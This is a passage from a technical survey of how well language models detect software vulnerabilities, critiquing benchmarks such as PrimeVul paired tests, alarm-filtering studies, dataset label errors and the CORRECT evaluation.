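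In a later vendor benchmark, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with a guided prompt had a precision of about 70%, but their recall was only 13% and 9%. In 2025, Semgrep had measured a precision of 14% and 18% for agents on a different test. Semgrep's own product came out ahead in the later benchmark, with a recall of 44% at similar precision.

Researchers can get some idea of what a tool misses by reading a sample of the code it did not flag. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security survey of servers that connect AI models to outside tools, did this for its scanner and found a real problem in 2 of 120 unflagged files, or 1.7%. That is the share of unflagged files with a problem, which can be much lower than the share of problems the scanner missed. Jev, for example, missed 12% of the vulnerable functions, but only 1.2% of the functions it cleared were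 vulnerable. When vulnerable code is rare, nearly everything a model clears is safe, even if the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities.

### Sorting alarms that a static analyser has raised

A language model can also filter a static analyser's alarms, reading each one and deciding whether to keep or discard it. The base rate is then much higher, because the analyser has already set aside most of the safe code. In the two studies below, between 24% and 56% of the alarms were real. With Jev's error rates unchanged, precision would rise from 7% to 34% at a base rate of 24%. The model's task is also narrower, since each alarm gives the line and the type of flaw to check.

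The safe code that remains looked dangerous to an analyser, so a model may well wrongly flag a larger share of it than of ordinary safe code. How well the filter works has to be measured on real alarms.

*Sifting the Noise*, a study from Monash University, tested several agents and models on 50 CodeQL alarms from 26 Java projects. One researcher labelled nearly all of the alarms by hand, and 19 were judged real and 31 false. In the study's best-known result, an agent running GPT-5 recognised 93.3% of the false alarms. The published percentages work out to 28 of 30 false alarms discarded, but also 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. Two alarms seem to have produced no verdict. The same agent framework with Claude Sonnet 4 discarded 21 of the 31 false alarms and 2 of the 19 real ones. That would leave a user 27 alarms to read, 17 of them real, which raises the share of real alarms from 38% to 63%.

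The study also covered 50 alarms from C and C++ projects whose flaws were fixed after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the fixes. Of these, 28 were real. When run as an agent that could move between files, the model discarded 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly discarded one real alarm. Given a single prompt, it recognised only 8 of the 22 false alarms. The difference is large, although 50 alarms is a small test.

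The meaning of "precision" in such studies depends on which class they count as "positive". These two tests count false alarms as positive, so precision is the share of discarded alarms that were false, and a low value means that the filter discarded real vulnerabilities. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) scores its filter the same way. Its F1 of 0.955 for GPT-5 on 58 real-world alarms corresponds to discarding 32 of 35 false alarms and none of the 23 real ones.

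In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms that the company's own analyser had raised on its advertising software. The alarms covered three kinds of bug: use of an invalid pointer, access beyond the end of an array, and division by zero. Developers and reviewers had judged 105 alarms real and 328 false, so 76% were false. Du and colleagues call this a "false positive rate", but it is a false discovery rate.

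With a plain prompt, four language models had a precision of 0.26 to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for keeping every alarm. Precision stayed low despite the higher base rate because the models could barely tell real bugs from false alarms. LineVul, an older fine-tuned classifier, dismissed every alarm, including all 105 real bugs, and still had an accuracy of 0.76 because the other alarms were false.

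The best method, LLM4PFA, uses further static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the faulty line. The model, which can look up surrounding code, then judges whether they can all hold at once. LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4, it would leave about 112 alarms, 92 of them real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, as one round of review does at Tencent, reading them would take about 19 hours instead of 72.

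That saving means missing about 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues say that companies expect 90% recall, which none of the four models reached with LLM4PFA, and they conclude that some human review is still necessary. Their 433 alarms also exclude many with incomplete code. If those were included, more than 90% of the alarms would be false. If 10% of the alarms were real and the method's error rates stayed the same, its precision with Claude Opus 4 would drop from 0.83 to about 0.62.

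A filter also can't recover flaws the analyser missed. If the analyser finds half of the flaws in a project and the filter keeps 88% of those, the two together find 44%.

Filtering out false alarms can discard fewer real bugs if the language model doesn't make the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system in which the language model only reconstructs the surrounding code that a conventional program analysis needs. The analysis then tries to prove that the reported error cannot happen, and the system discards the alarm only if the proof succeeds. On 200 alarms from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real, EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and discarded no confirmed bugs. When the researchers let the language model make the final decision, the system discarded some real bugs.

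## Testing a model on vulnerable code and its repaired version

A good classifier should stop flagging a function as vulnerable once a developer has repaired it. A model that still flags the repaired function was probably reacting to something the repair left in place, such as a call to `strcpy`. The most direct check is to give the model both versions and see whether its verdict changes.

### PrimeVul and the four outcomes of a pair

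Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced this way of scoring together with PrimeVul, the dataset behind several results in earlier sections. They merged four older collections of security fixes in C and C++, removed duplicates and tightened the labelling rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one a security fix changed, or if the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database names it. It also counts if the entry names its file and the fix changed no other function in that file. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, from 755 projects.

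For the paired test, Ding and colleagues matched vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and kept the 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The model judges whether each version is vulnerable, so each pair has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Verdict on the vulnerable version | Verdict on the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
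| Both flagged | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Both cleared | not vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| Reversed | not vulnerable | vulnerable |

A model gets the `greet` pair right only if it flags the version that copies the name without checking its length and clears the version that checks it. A model that flags both versions gets one of the two verdicts right but no credit for the pair.

Ding and colleagues tested models on the 564 most recent pairs. StarCoder2, an open model that they fine-tuned on older PrimeVul functions, called both versions safe in 88% of pairs and judged both correctly in 2.3%. GPT-4, given two worked examples in the prompt, called both versions vulnerable in 72% of pairs and judged both correctly in 5.1%. When it reasoned step by step before answering, it got both versions right in 12.9% of pairs and both wrong in 8.3%. Random guessing got both right in 22.7% of pairs,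 and Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not beat it.

### What a coin would score

That conclusion is too harsh, because random guessing has an advantage on this measure. Take again the random guesser, which flags each version with probability p whatever the code contains. The two verdicts are independent, so the chances of the four outcomes are:

- both flagged: p × p = p²
- both cleared: (1 − p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p)²
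- pair-correct: p × (1 − p)
- reversed: (1 − p) × p

For a fair coin, p is 0.5 and each outcome has a 25% chance. No other value of p gives a higher pair-correct score. A guesser that flags 90% of functions gets 9% of pairs right, as does one that flags 10%. The coin scores higher because the two versions get different verdicts half of the time, and in half of those cases both verdicts are correct.

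A coin also reverses 25% of pairs. For every p, the pair-correct and reversed rates are equal on average, so their difference, which Cichoń and Dmitruk call the net score, averages zero. This holds even if p varies from one function to the next, provided that the fix doesn't change p. For example, a program that flags every function containing `strcpy` has a net score of zero on any set of pairs whose fixes don't change the `strcpy` calls.

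By this measure GPT-4 did slightly better than chance. With step-by-step reasoning it judged both versions correctly in 73 pairs and got both wrong in 47, a net score of 4.6 percentage points. If the fixes had no effect on its verdicts, each of those 120 pairs would have been equally likely to be right or wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The fixes probably did affect GPT-4's verdicts, but only in a few pairs.

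The net score is also the recall minus the false positive rate, which is the Youden's index that OWASP uses. Recall is the share of pairs that are pair-correct plus the share with both versions flagged. The false positive rate is the share that are reversed plus the share with both flagged, so the both-flagged pairs cancel out in the subtraction. Accuracy on the same functions is 50% plus half the net score, so a net score of 20 points means that 60% of the verdicts are right.

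### Results for 68 models

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published paired results for 68 models. They tested seven through providers' APIs on all six of their sets of pairs. The other 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion weights, which they ran themselves on 1,000 pairs from their own set. That set combines pairs from PrimeVul, pairs they extracted from fixes for known vulnerabilities, and pairs from ARVO, a collection of flaws that other researchers reproduced by running the code. Each model judged one version at a time, giving three verdicts, and the majority counted.

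Across the 42 combinations of API model and set, pair-correct ranged from 6% to 25%. Random guessing has an expected score of 25%, which is higher than nearly all of these results, but the net scores are more informative. For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval of the net score includes zero, so the data can't distinguish them from random guessing. All 37 are open models. Thirty models, including all seven API models, scored clearly above zero, by 3 to 22 points, and one, a modified version of Llama, scored clearly below zero.

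Of the 68 models, 64 gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than independent guesses would, so a net score of zero doesn't mean that a model answers at random. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, flagged 48% of functions. A guesser with that flag rate would flag both versions in 23% of pairs and clear both in 27%, but Qwen3-Coder flagged both in 41% and cleared both in 45%. Its verdicts clearly depended on the function, but mostly on the text that the fix left unchanged. Three of the four exceptions flagged almost everything, which leaves little room for extra agreement.

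Specialised training did not help, as seven open models tuned for security work had net scores between −3 and +4 points. The two best open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and a variant of it modified to stop refusing requests, scored 21 and 22 points, about the same as the best API model. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 12 points, while its base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored −2.

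### Four models compared

The table shows how four of the API models did on the same 1,000 pairs. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of pairs the model judged correctly among those where it gave the two versions different verdicts.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | Right when verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
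| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 65% |

Claude Opus 4.8 is about six points ahead of Qwen3-8B on net score, although Qwen3-8B, with only 8 billion weights, has the higher pair-correct score. Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of pairs and Opus reversed 1.9%, so a good part of Qwen3-8B's pair-correct score looks like luck. Opus rarely gave the two versions different verdicts, but when it did, it was right nine times in ten.

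GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B have almost the same net score for different reasons. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly all the code as vulnerable and seldom changed its verdict between the two versions, but when it did, it was mostly right. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in about a third of pairs and was wrong in a third of those.

For a developer, the most informative figure may be how often a model that flags vulnerable code still flags it after the repair. GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable versions, and in 88% of those cases it also flagged the repaired version. This repeat rate was 75% for Opus and 68% for Grok 4.3 and Qwen3-8B. Some of the repeated alarms may be correct, because a repaired function can contain a second flaw that nobody has reported.

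These rankings hold only roughly across datasets. Grok and Opus both average 11.4 points over the six, Qwen3-8B averages 9.0 and GPT-5.2 averages 5.6. Grok's clear lead over Opus in the table comes from one dataset.

### What a probe finds inside the models

A low score could mean that the model has no useful information about the flaw, or that it has some but doesn't use it in its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried to distinguish these possibilities with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. They trained the probe on labelled functions from some projects and tested it on pairs from others. A pair counted as correct if the probe gave the vulnerable version a higher score than the repaired one, so random guessing would get 50%.

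The researchers ran the full comparison on six of the models. The probe ranked 81% to 82% of all 1,000 pairs correctly. Scored the same way, with a coin flip for ties, the models' own verdicts ranked 50% to 52% correctly for three models and 55% to 57% for the other three. The researchers also asked each model a yes-or-no question and compared the probability of "yes" for the two versions. This ranked 45% to 55% of pairs correctly, so an alarm threshold set too low or too high is not the only reason for the models' errors.

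The repaired version is the longer one in 87.5% of the pairs, so a rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable beats the probe without any knowledge of security. The probe's results may therefore reflect code length rather than the models recognising flaws that they fail to report. To account for this, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked separately at pairs of nearly equal length and at pairs in which the fix removed code. They also compared the probe with a baseline that uses only how often each word and symbol appears. The probe figures below are for 67 models.

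| Pairs | Probe | Word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76% to 83% | 73% |
| 564 whose lengths differ by under 5% | 78% (median) | 64% |
| 125 in which the fix removed code | 55% (median) | 45% |

The second row shows that the probe does more than measure length. The third suggests that it mainly detects the kind of code that fixes add. Most fixes add code, often a check like the three lines in the repaired `greet`. A probe that has learned that such lines usually mark the repaired version would rank the two versions of `greet` correctly without any information about whether the name can overflow the buffer. If a developer fixed a flaw by deleting a faulty line, that probe would have no added lines to detect, and the actual probe performs close to chance on those pairs.

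The probe worked about equally well on all 67 models, including ones whose verdicts were no better than chance, so its results reveal little about any model's skill. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not run the probe on an untrained network with random weights, which would have shown how much of the signal comes from the text alone. They also did not alter the activations to see whether the verdicts change, so it is unknown whether the models use the information the probe detects.

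### Why GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of pairs right

The probe had an easier task than the models, because ranking two versions doesn't require deciding whether either one is vulnerable. The same difference probably explains a result that seems to contradict the results above. In *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broad evaluation of 26 models on coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs right, and ten of the models got more than 70% right.

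Gao and colleagues used the same four outcomes as Ding and colleagues and took their pairs from the same dataset. But they gave the model both versions together and had it return a pair of labels, whereas Cichoń and Dmitruk gave it one version at a time. A model that has both versions can compare them and look for the added check. It may also infer that exactly one is vulnerable. GPT-4.1 gave the two versions different labels in 97.8% of pairs, which suggests that it made this inference.

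Guessing which version in each pair is vulnerable and labeling the other safe gets 50% of pairs right, so GPT-4.1's score should be compared with 50%, though even that baseline may be too low. On Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, many of which come from PrimeVul, calling the shorter version vulnerable would be right about nine times in ten. GPT-4.1 may have relied on more than length, but we can't tell from its score alone.

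The effect of the procedure is easier to see with DeepSeek-R1 because both studies tested it. On PrimeVul pairs, it got 17% right in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test and 81.7% in Gao and colleagues' test, where an updated version got 72.5%. The studies used different prompts and different samples of 200 pairs, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

GPT-4.1's results on single functions also fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues gave it 200 functions one at a time, about half of them vulnerable, and it judged 59.8% correctly. If it could judge each version of a pair separately as well as its paired score implies, it should have judged about 92% correctly.

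When shown both versions side by side, GPT-3.5 got 13.0% of pairs right and reversed 47.9%. A model with no information would reverse about as many as it got right, so GPT-3.5 was probably following a misleading cue, perhaps the versions' length or their position in the prompt. Gao and colleagues do not print the paired prompt or give the order of the two versions, and a fixed order could help some models and hurt others.

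Showing a model both versions side by side is a reasonable test of whether it can review a proposed fix, since a reviewer has both versions. It is a poor test of whether the model can find unknown flaws, because no repaired version exists yet.

### A four-agent system that flagged 86 of 102 repaired samples

Some developers try to get better verdicts by combining several agents. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) uses four, which check for security flaws, incorrect behaviour, slow code and poor style. The agents match code against known patterns and retrieve similar examples. The security and speed agents also send every sample to Claude Opus 4.5, the correctness agent does so only in some cases, and the style agent never does. The system flags the code if either the security or the correctness agent raises a concern.

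Rajan tested it in February 2026 on 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 repaired ones from PyVul, a set of real flaws in Python packages. The system found an average of 82.7% of the vulnerable samples over three runs. It also flagged 86 of the 102 repaired samples as vulnerable. Rajan presents the 82.7% as a success because it slightly exceeds the 81.3% that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached on PyVul. Rajan scored each sample separately, so there is no pair-correct figure, but recall minus the false positive rate can be calculated for three settings of the system.

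| Setting | Vulnerable samples flagged | Repaired samples flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.7% | 85.0% | −2.3 points |
| Without retrieved examples | 92.0% | 94.1% | −2.1 points |
| Weighted vote of the agents | 37.7% | 35.3% | +2.4 points |

With about 100 samples of each kind, none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The settings changed how often the system raised an alarm but had no visible effect on whether the alarm was right. Rajan argues that the false alarms are acceptable in a security audit because missing a vulnerability is worse. The same argument would justify flagging all 202 samples, which gives 100% recall and 49.5% precision, both higher than the system's 82.7% and 48.8%. Flagging everything is also free, while the system costs $0.46 and takes 55 seconds per sample.

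Rajan's explanation is that the underlying model reacts to the dangerous operation and misses the protection around it. For example, a function that handles a web address may differ from its repaired version by a single validation call, and the model flags both as vulnerable.

At least one multi-agent system has done far better. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2026 result by Wang and Huang, whose system got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. The system first writes a behavioural contract, a statement of how the code must behave. The next best result that Cichoń and Dmitruk found on any public set of pairs, without fine-tuning, is about 22%. A single result so far above the rest needs to be replicated, but it suggests that stating the requirement before judging the code may help.

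### Objections to the paired test

Low scores make the models hard to rank. When Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked the seven API models on each of the six sets, they could reliably separate models in adjacent ranks in only 3 of 36 comparisons. Repeating the sampling alone changes pair-correct by about one to two points on a set of 200 pairs, so they treat three-point differences there as noise. The rough order is more consistent across sets than it would be with random rankings, but this is partly because Cichoń and Dmitruk's own set includes PrimeVul pairs.

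The models may also have seen the test code during training (contamination), since most of the sets are public and older than the models. Memorised fixes would normally raise a score, so contamination is a weak explanation for low scores, but it could distort the ranking. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, reduced the risk by collecting 263 pairs from Linux and Chromium flaws disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the release of the language models they tested. They checked each fix by hand. Most models still failed to distinguish the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones.

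A more serious limitation is that Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt. Gao and colleagues found that a prompt's wording can change vulnerability detection scores a good deal, so another prompt might raise some of the net scores. Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs are all C or C++ code, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs. Even an expert can't decide some of them from the function alone, because the answer depends on code elsewhere in the program. If that were true of half the pairs, a perfect reader who called both versions safe whenever the code was inconclusive would get only 50% of the pairs right. Grok's 25% would then be half the best possible score, but without a human baseline that 50% maximum is a guess.

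The test is also harder than ordinary use in one respect. Every safe function in it is a near copy of a vulnerable one, while most functions in a real program look nothing like known vulnerable code, so the four models' false positive rates of 55% to 84% are probably higher than they would be on ordinary code. Stronger models have come out since Cichoń and Dmitruk ran their tests, and these scores don't show how well the newer ones can tell vulnerable code from its repaired version.

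## When the code shown is not enough to decide, or the label is wrong

When a test marks a model's verdict as wrong, the model may have made a mistake, but the label may also be wrong, or the snippet may not contain enough information for even an expert to decide. The scores in the previous sections count all of these cases as model errors. Researchers who re-read the test data by hand have found that wrong labels and undecidable snippets are both common.

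### Labels taken from fixing commits

In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of four C and C++ datasets. They read the commit behind each label to decide whether the function was related to the reported flaw. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) did a similar check on 100 functions from each of three datasets, which took two researchers more than 150 hours. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team found correct.

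| Dataset | Source of the labels | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | commits with security keywords, then a manual check | 80% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | patches linked from CVE records | 54% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | security fixes in open-source projects | not checked | 65% |
| D2A | static analyser warnings that disappeared after a commit | 29% | not checked |
| Juliet | artificial examples | 100% | not checked |

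The two teams' figures for Devign differ by more than chance would explain. Risse and colleagues suggest two reasons why Croft and colleagues' figure is higher. The more convincing one is that Croft and colleagues accepted some functions that merely call vulnerable code and counted doubtful cases as correct, while Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that caused the flaw. Some of the disagreement is therefore about where a flaw is located. The other suggested reason is that the higher figure covers safe functions too, but Croft and colleagues checked only "vulnerable" labels.

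Risse and colleagues found 146 wrong labels and gave a reason for each. In 71 cases, the developer had changed the function only to accommodate a fix elsewhere. For example, if a developer fixes `greet` by adding a parameter for the buffer size, every function that calls `greet` must change in the same commit. A dataset that labels every changed function as vulnerable would include those callers. In another 41 cases, the commit was not a security fix. Croft and colleagues report that D2A had many such errors, partly because its creators' tool misread words such as "memory" in commit messages. The remaining 34 functions had unrelated edits, such as new comments, in the same commit as the fix.

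Label errors on this scale can make a perfect classifier score worse than one that flags everything. If a balanced test has 100 functions labelled "vulnerable", of which only 47 are, and 100 correctly labelled safe functions, a perfect model flags only the 47 and is scored as missing the other 53. Its F1 is 94 / (94 + 0 + 53), or 0.64, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything.

Wrong labels also affect models that learn from them. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on the original labels, then tested it on functions whose labels they had corrected by hand. Its precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A. All of these functions had originally been labelled "vulnerable", so precision must have been 100% before the correction. The new values, 71%, 50% and 20%, are close to the shares of correct labels in the table. LineVul apparently flagged mislabelled functions about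 as often as vulnerable ones.

### What a "safe" label means

"Safe" labels are harder to check because nobody can prove that a function has no flaws. Big-Vul labels functions in a repaired file as safe if the fix did not change them, but people later reported flaws in some of these functions.

In a paired test, "safe" means only that the developer has removed one particular flaw. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, found ten cases in PrimeVul's test pairs where similar code from the same project has opposite labels. In the clearest case, from the Ruby interpreter mruby, one function appears as the repaired version for one 2022 vulnerability and as the vulnerable version for another. The two texts differ by at most one character, so a model that gives both the same verdict will get one wrong.

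Wang and Huang conclude that code is secure or insecure only relative to a stated requirement. A simpler explanation is that the mruby function was vulnerable both times and one label is wrong. Test prompts usually ask whether a function contains any vulnerability, and this one did.

Wang and Huang also reviewed 97 alarms that their system had raised on repaired functions and judged that 17 pointed to real security concerns. In one function from the emulator QEMU, the developers had left a comment that the code still needed to detect a buffer that is too short.

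### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Risse and colleagues next looked at the 151 functions that really were vulnerable and found that a reader could not identify any of them as vulnerable from the function alone. The two researchers judged the functions separately and agreed on 98% of them.

The missing information was usually about another function that the code calls (43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset) or about the values that callers pass in (40% to 47%). The rest depended on type definitions, global settings or the system the program runs on. One function, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by a parameter without checking whether it is zero. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but the function alone doesn't show whether any caller can.

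Functions labelled "safe" have the same problem. Risse and colleagues tried to invent surrounding programs that would make 90 of them vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. The repaired `greet` could probably be made vulnerable the same way, because a caller that passes a null pointer instead of a name would crash it at `strlen`.

This standard is very strict, because almost any C function that takes a pointer is unsafe in some imaginable program. A reviewer would still be right to worry more about the first version of `greet` than the second. So the counts show that a function's text rarely proves a verdict, but the text can still make one verdict more likely.

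Fine-tuned classifiers had nonetheless scored high on these datasets. To see how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function. On Big-Vul it had an F1 of 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published detector. Flagging everything would have scored only about 0.1 because few of the functions are vulnerable, so word counts alone must predict many of the labels. On Devign the classifier scored 0.62, about the same as flagging everything would. On DiverseVul it scored 0.11, far below the best detector's 0.48. High scores can therefore come from regularities in a dataset, although Risse and colleagues note that they have not shown that published detectors work this way. Prompted models have less opportunity to exploit such regularities because they are not trained on the dataset's labels for the test.

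### A repaired function that still looks unsafe

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, describe a real function that a model can misjudge for good reasons. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who ran agents on 24 live projects.) The function, `enl_ipc_get`, receives a long message in pieces of up to 12 characters and joins them together. This is a simplified version of its main part after the fix:

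```c
size_t len;    /* before the fix: unsigned short len; */

len += strlen(buff);
message = erealloc(message, len + 1);
strcat(message, buff);
```

The first line of the main part adds the length of the new piece to the running total, the next allocates enough memory for the longer message, and the last appends the piece. Before the fix, `len` had a type that cannot exceed 65,535 and wraps around to zero after that. Once a message grew past that length, the program allocated too little memory, and `strcat` wrote past the end of it. The fix uses a type that can hold much larger numbers.

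The repaired version still looks dangerous. C's standard function for resizing memory, `realloc`, returns a null pointer when no memory is available, and if `erealloc` did the same, `strcat` would try to write to an invalid address. Given only the repaired function, GPT-4o made this argument and called the code vulnerable, which counts as a false positive in the test.

The answer is in another part of the program, simplified here:

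```c
void *erealloc(void *ptr, size_t n) {
    void *p = realloc(ptr, n);
    if (p == NULL)
        eprintf("out of memory");    /* prints a message and exits */
    return p;
}
```

If `realloc` fails, `erealloc` calls `eprintf`, which ends the program, so `strcat` never receives a null pointer. A reader has to follow two calls out of `enl_ipc_get` to learn this. C programmers often use names like `erealloc` for functions that exit on failure, so an experienced reader might guess the answer but could not be sure.

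The same function also shows how a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the vulnerable version along with the code of the functions it calls. GPT-4o flagged it because the function reads 12 characters of input without checking that there are 12. According to Li and colleagues, this is not a flaw because the input is always long enough. A test that scores only the verdict would count GPT-4o's answer as correct. The code of the called functions could not have shown whether the input is long enough, because its length depends on the caller.

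### The CORRECT evaluation

Li and colleagues built an evaluation called CORRECT to address both missing context and wrong labels. It has 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from 364 projects, covering 99 CWE types. They checked 50 pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels correct. For each pair, a program collected the functions that the code calls, down to two levels, and the relevant type definitions, macros and global variables. This context averages about 13,000 tokens, compared with about 1,600 for the functions.

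The study tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs, chosen to cover ten broad categories of weakness. The models ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families. Each model had to explain its verdict, and GPT-4o then compared the explanation with the public description of the flaw and the code that fixed it.

A model got credit on a vulnerable function only if its explanation included the real cause. An alarm on a repaired function counted as a false positive only if it was about the flaw the developer had fixed or a line the fix had added. If the alarm was about something else, lenient scoring counted the function as correctly cleared. Under strict scoring, the model was told to ignore that concern and look again, up to four times, and a false positive was recorded if it then raised the fixed flaw.

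With only the function and ordinary scoring, most models were 50% to 55% accurate, which is close to guessing. With context and strict scoring, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, nearly 80% precision and a pair-correct score of 37%. Smaller models reached about 60% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier tests underestimated language models by leaving out the context.

### Whether earlier tests underestimated the models

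DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of 67% is well above chance. It corresponds to a net score of about 34 points, and none of the 68 models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's single-function test scored above 22. But several features of CORRECT made the task easier than finding an unknown flaw.

Li and colleagues used the known flaw to select the context. Their program started from the code involved in the vulnerability, followed the data forwards and backwards, and kept only the code connected to it. In the prompt, they described the true CWE type, marked the relevant statements with a comment, and told the model to concentrate on them. Someone searching for an unknown flaw has none of this information.

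These hints make CORRECT more like sorting a static analyser's alarms, which also give a line and a type of flaw. Li and colleagues say they intend CORRECT as a way to evaluate models, not as a detector. It is a reasonable test of whether a model can reason about a suspected flaw once it has the facts.

The scoring also changes what precision means. If a model flags the first version of `greet` because of the overflow and the repaired version because of an imagined problem in the `printf` line, a developer would receive two alarms, one of them false, but the lenient scoring would count both answers as correct. Under strict scoring, the second answer would count against the model only if it also reported the overflow in the repaired code. DeepSeek-R1's precision of nearly 0.8 therefore means that it seldom repeated the old alarm after the fix, not that 80% of its alarms were right.

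Li and colleagues ignore the other alarms because some may be correct, or may be reasonable guesses where context is missing. The QEMU comment shows that this can happen. But nobody checked how many of the ignored alarms were correct, and counting none of them as errors favors the models. Scoring on the vulnerable functions is stricter than usual, because a model gets no credit for a correct verdict with the wrong explanation. Both scoring changes affect the final accuracy, so the rise from about 0.55 to 0.67 can't be attributed to context alone. GPT-4o's grading also adds some noise, as it was right in 91 of the 99 cases that people checked.

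AEGIS, built by Fang and colleagues, is a better guide to what context adds when nobody knows the answer in advance, because none of its steps uses the known fix. One agent reads the function and lists suspicious lines, treating everything that comes from outside as untrusted. A second traces the variables on those lines through the rest of the project and chooses which other functions to open. A third argues for and against each suspicion using only the collected code, and a fourth reviews the argument and can overturn it.

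AEGIS got 122 of PrimeVul's 435 pairs right, or 28%. It flagged 50% of the vulnerable functions and 37% of the repaired ones, so its net score is about 14 points, less than half of DeepSeek-R1's in CORRECT. The two tests used different models and different pairs, but such a large gap suggests that the hints and the scoring explain much of CORRECT's improvement. Li and colleagues are probably right that testing models on bare functions understates what they can do, but their test can't show how well models would do if nobody had marked where to look.

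### A contract written from the fix

The highest pair-correct score in the previous section, 64%, came from Wang and Huang's system of behavioural contracts, but the way the system writes these contracts makes the result much less impressive.

The system has three agents. The first receives the vulnerable function, its repaired version, the public description of the flaw and the developer's commit message, and cuts the code down to the relevant lines. The second uses this material to write the contract, a short specification that the repaired code meets and the vulnerable code violates. The third judges one version at a time against the contract. For example, the contract might require `greet` to return without copying the name if it has 24 characters or more. The third agent then only has to check whether the function contains this length test.

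With the contract, the system got 275 of 427 pairs right (64.4%). Without it, the same judging model, given the shortened code, got 85 right (19.9%). The contract therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the system could not have written it without the fix.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that their system depends on paired code but deny that this leaks the answer, arguing that the third agent never sees the other version and that other systems use the same paired test set. But those systems use the pairs only for scoring, while theirs also uses them to write the rule that decides each verdict. They also say that contracts could come from a project's existing tests or from human security experts. That may be practical where these are available, although a project that already had a test for the exact condition would probably have caught the flaw. The method seems better suited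 to checking whether a known flaw has returned or whether similar code elsewhere has the same flaw.

The system got more than a third of the pairs wrong even when the requirement was written out. It missed 60 vulnerable functions, and in about 25 of these the written requirement was incomplete. The models were small, with 9 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

### Detectors that look up past flaws

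Other systems add general knowledge about vulnerabilities, which is available before anyone knows whether the function is vulnerable. They use retrieval, which means searching a collection of past flaws or CWE entries for material that seems relevant to the function and adding it to the prompt. In *VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model guesses up to two likely types of flaw, and the system fetches matching entries from the CWE catalogue. The final prompt also describes the code's structure and summarizes what the function does. With GPT-4o, this system got 34% of PrimeVul's pairs right.

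Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues tried to reproduce such results in September 2026 (*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*). Of the 31 studies they knew of that use retrieval for this task, only six had published enough code and documentation to run. They compared five of the six systems on the PrimeVul pairs, using 22 open models with 3 to 32 billion weights.

The best result was 22%, from Vul-RAG. VulTriage reached 21%, but only five of the models produced enough readable answers with it to be scored. These results show that performance depends heavily on the model, but they don't refute Tang and colleagues' 34%, because GPT-4o was not among the models tested.

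It is unclear whether retrieval improved the verdicts, because the comparison did not include the same models without retrieval, and a score of 22% is within the range that Cichoń and Dmitruk found for commercial models with a plain prompt. Retrieval also doesn't supply the kind of fact that was missing for `enl_ipc_get`. A model can learn from a collection of past flaws what happens when a program runs out of memory, but not what this project's `erealloc` does.

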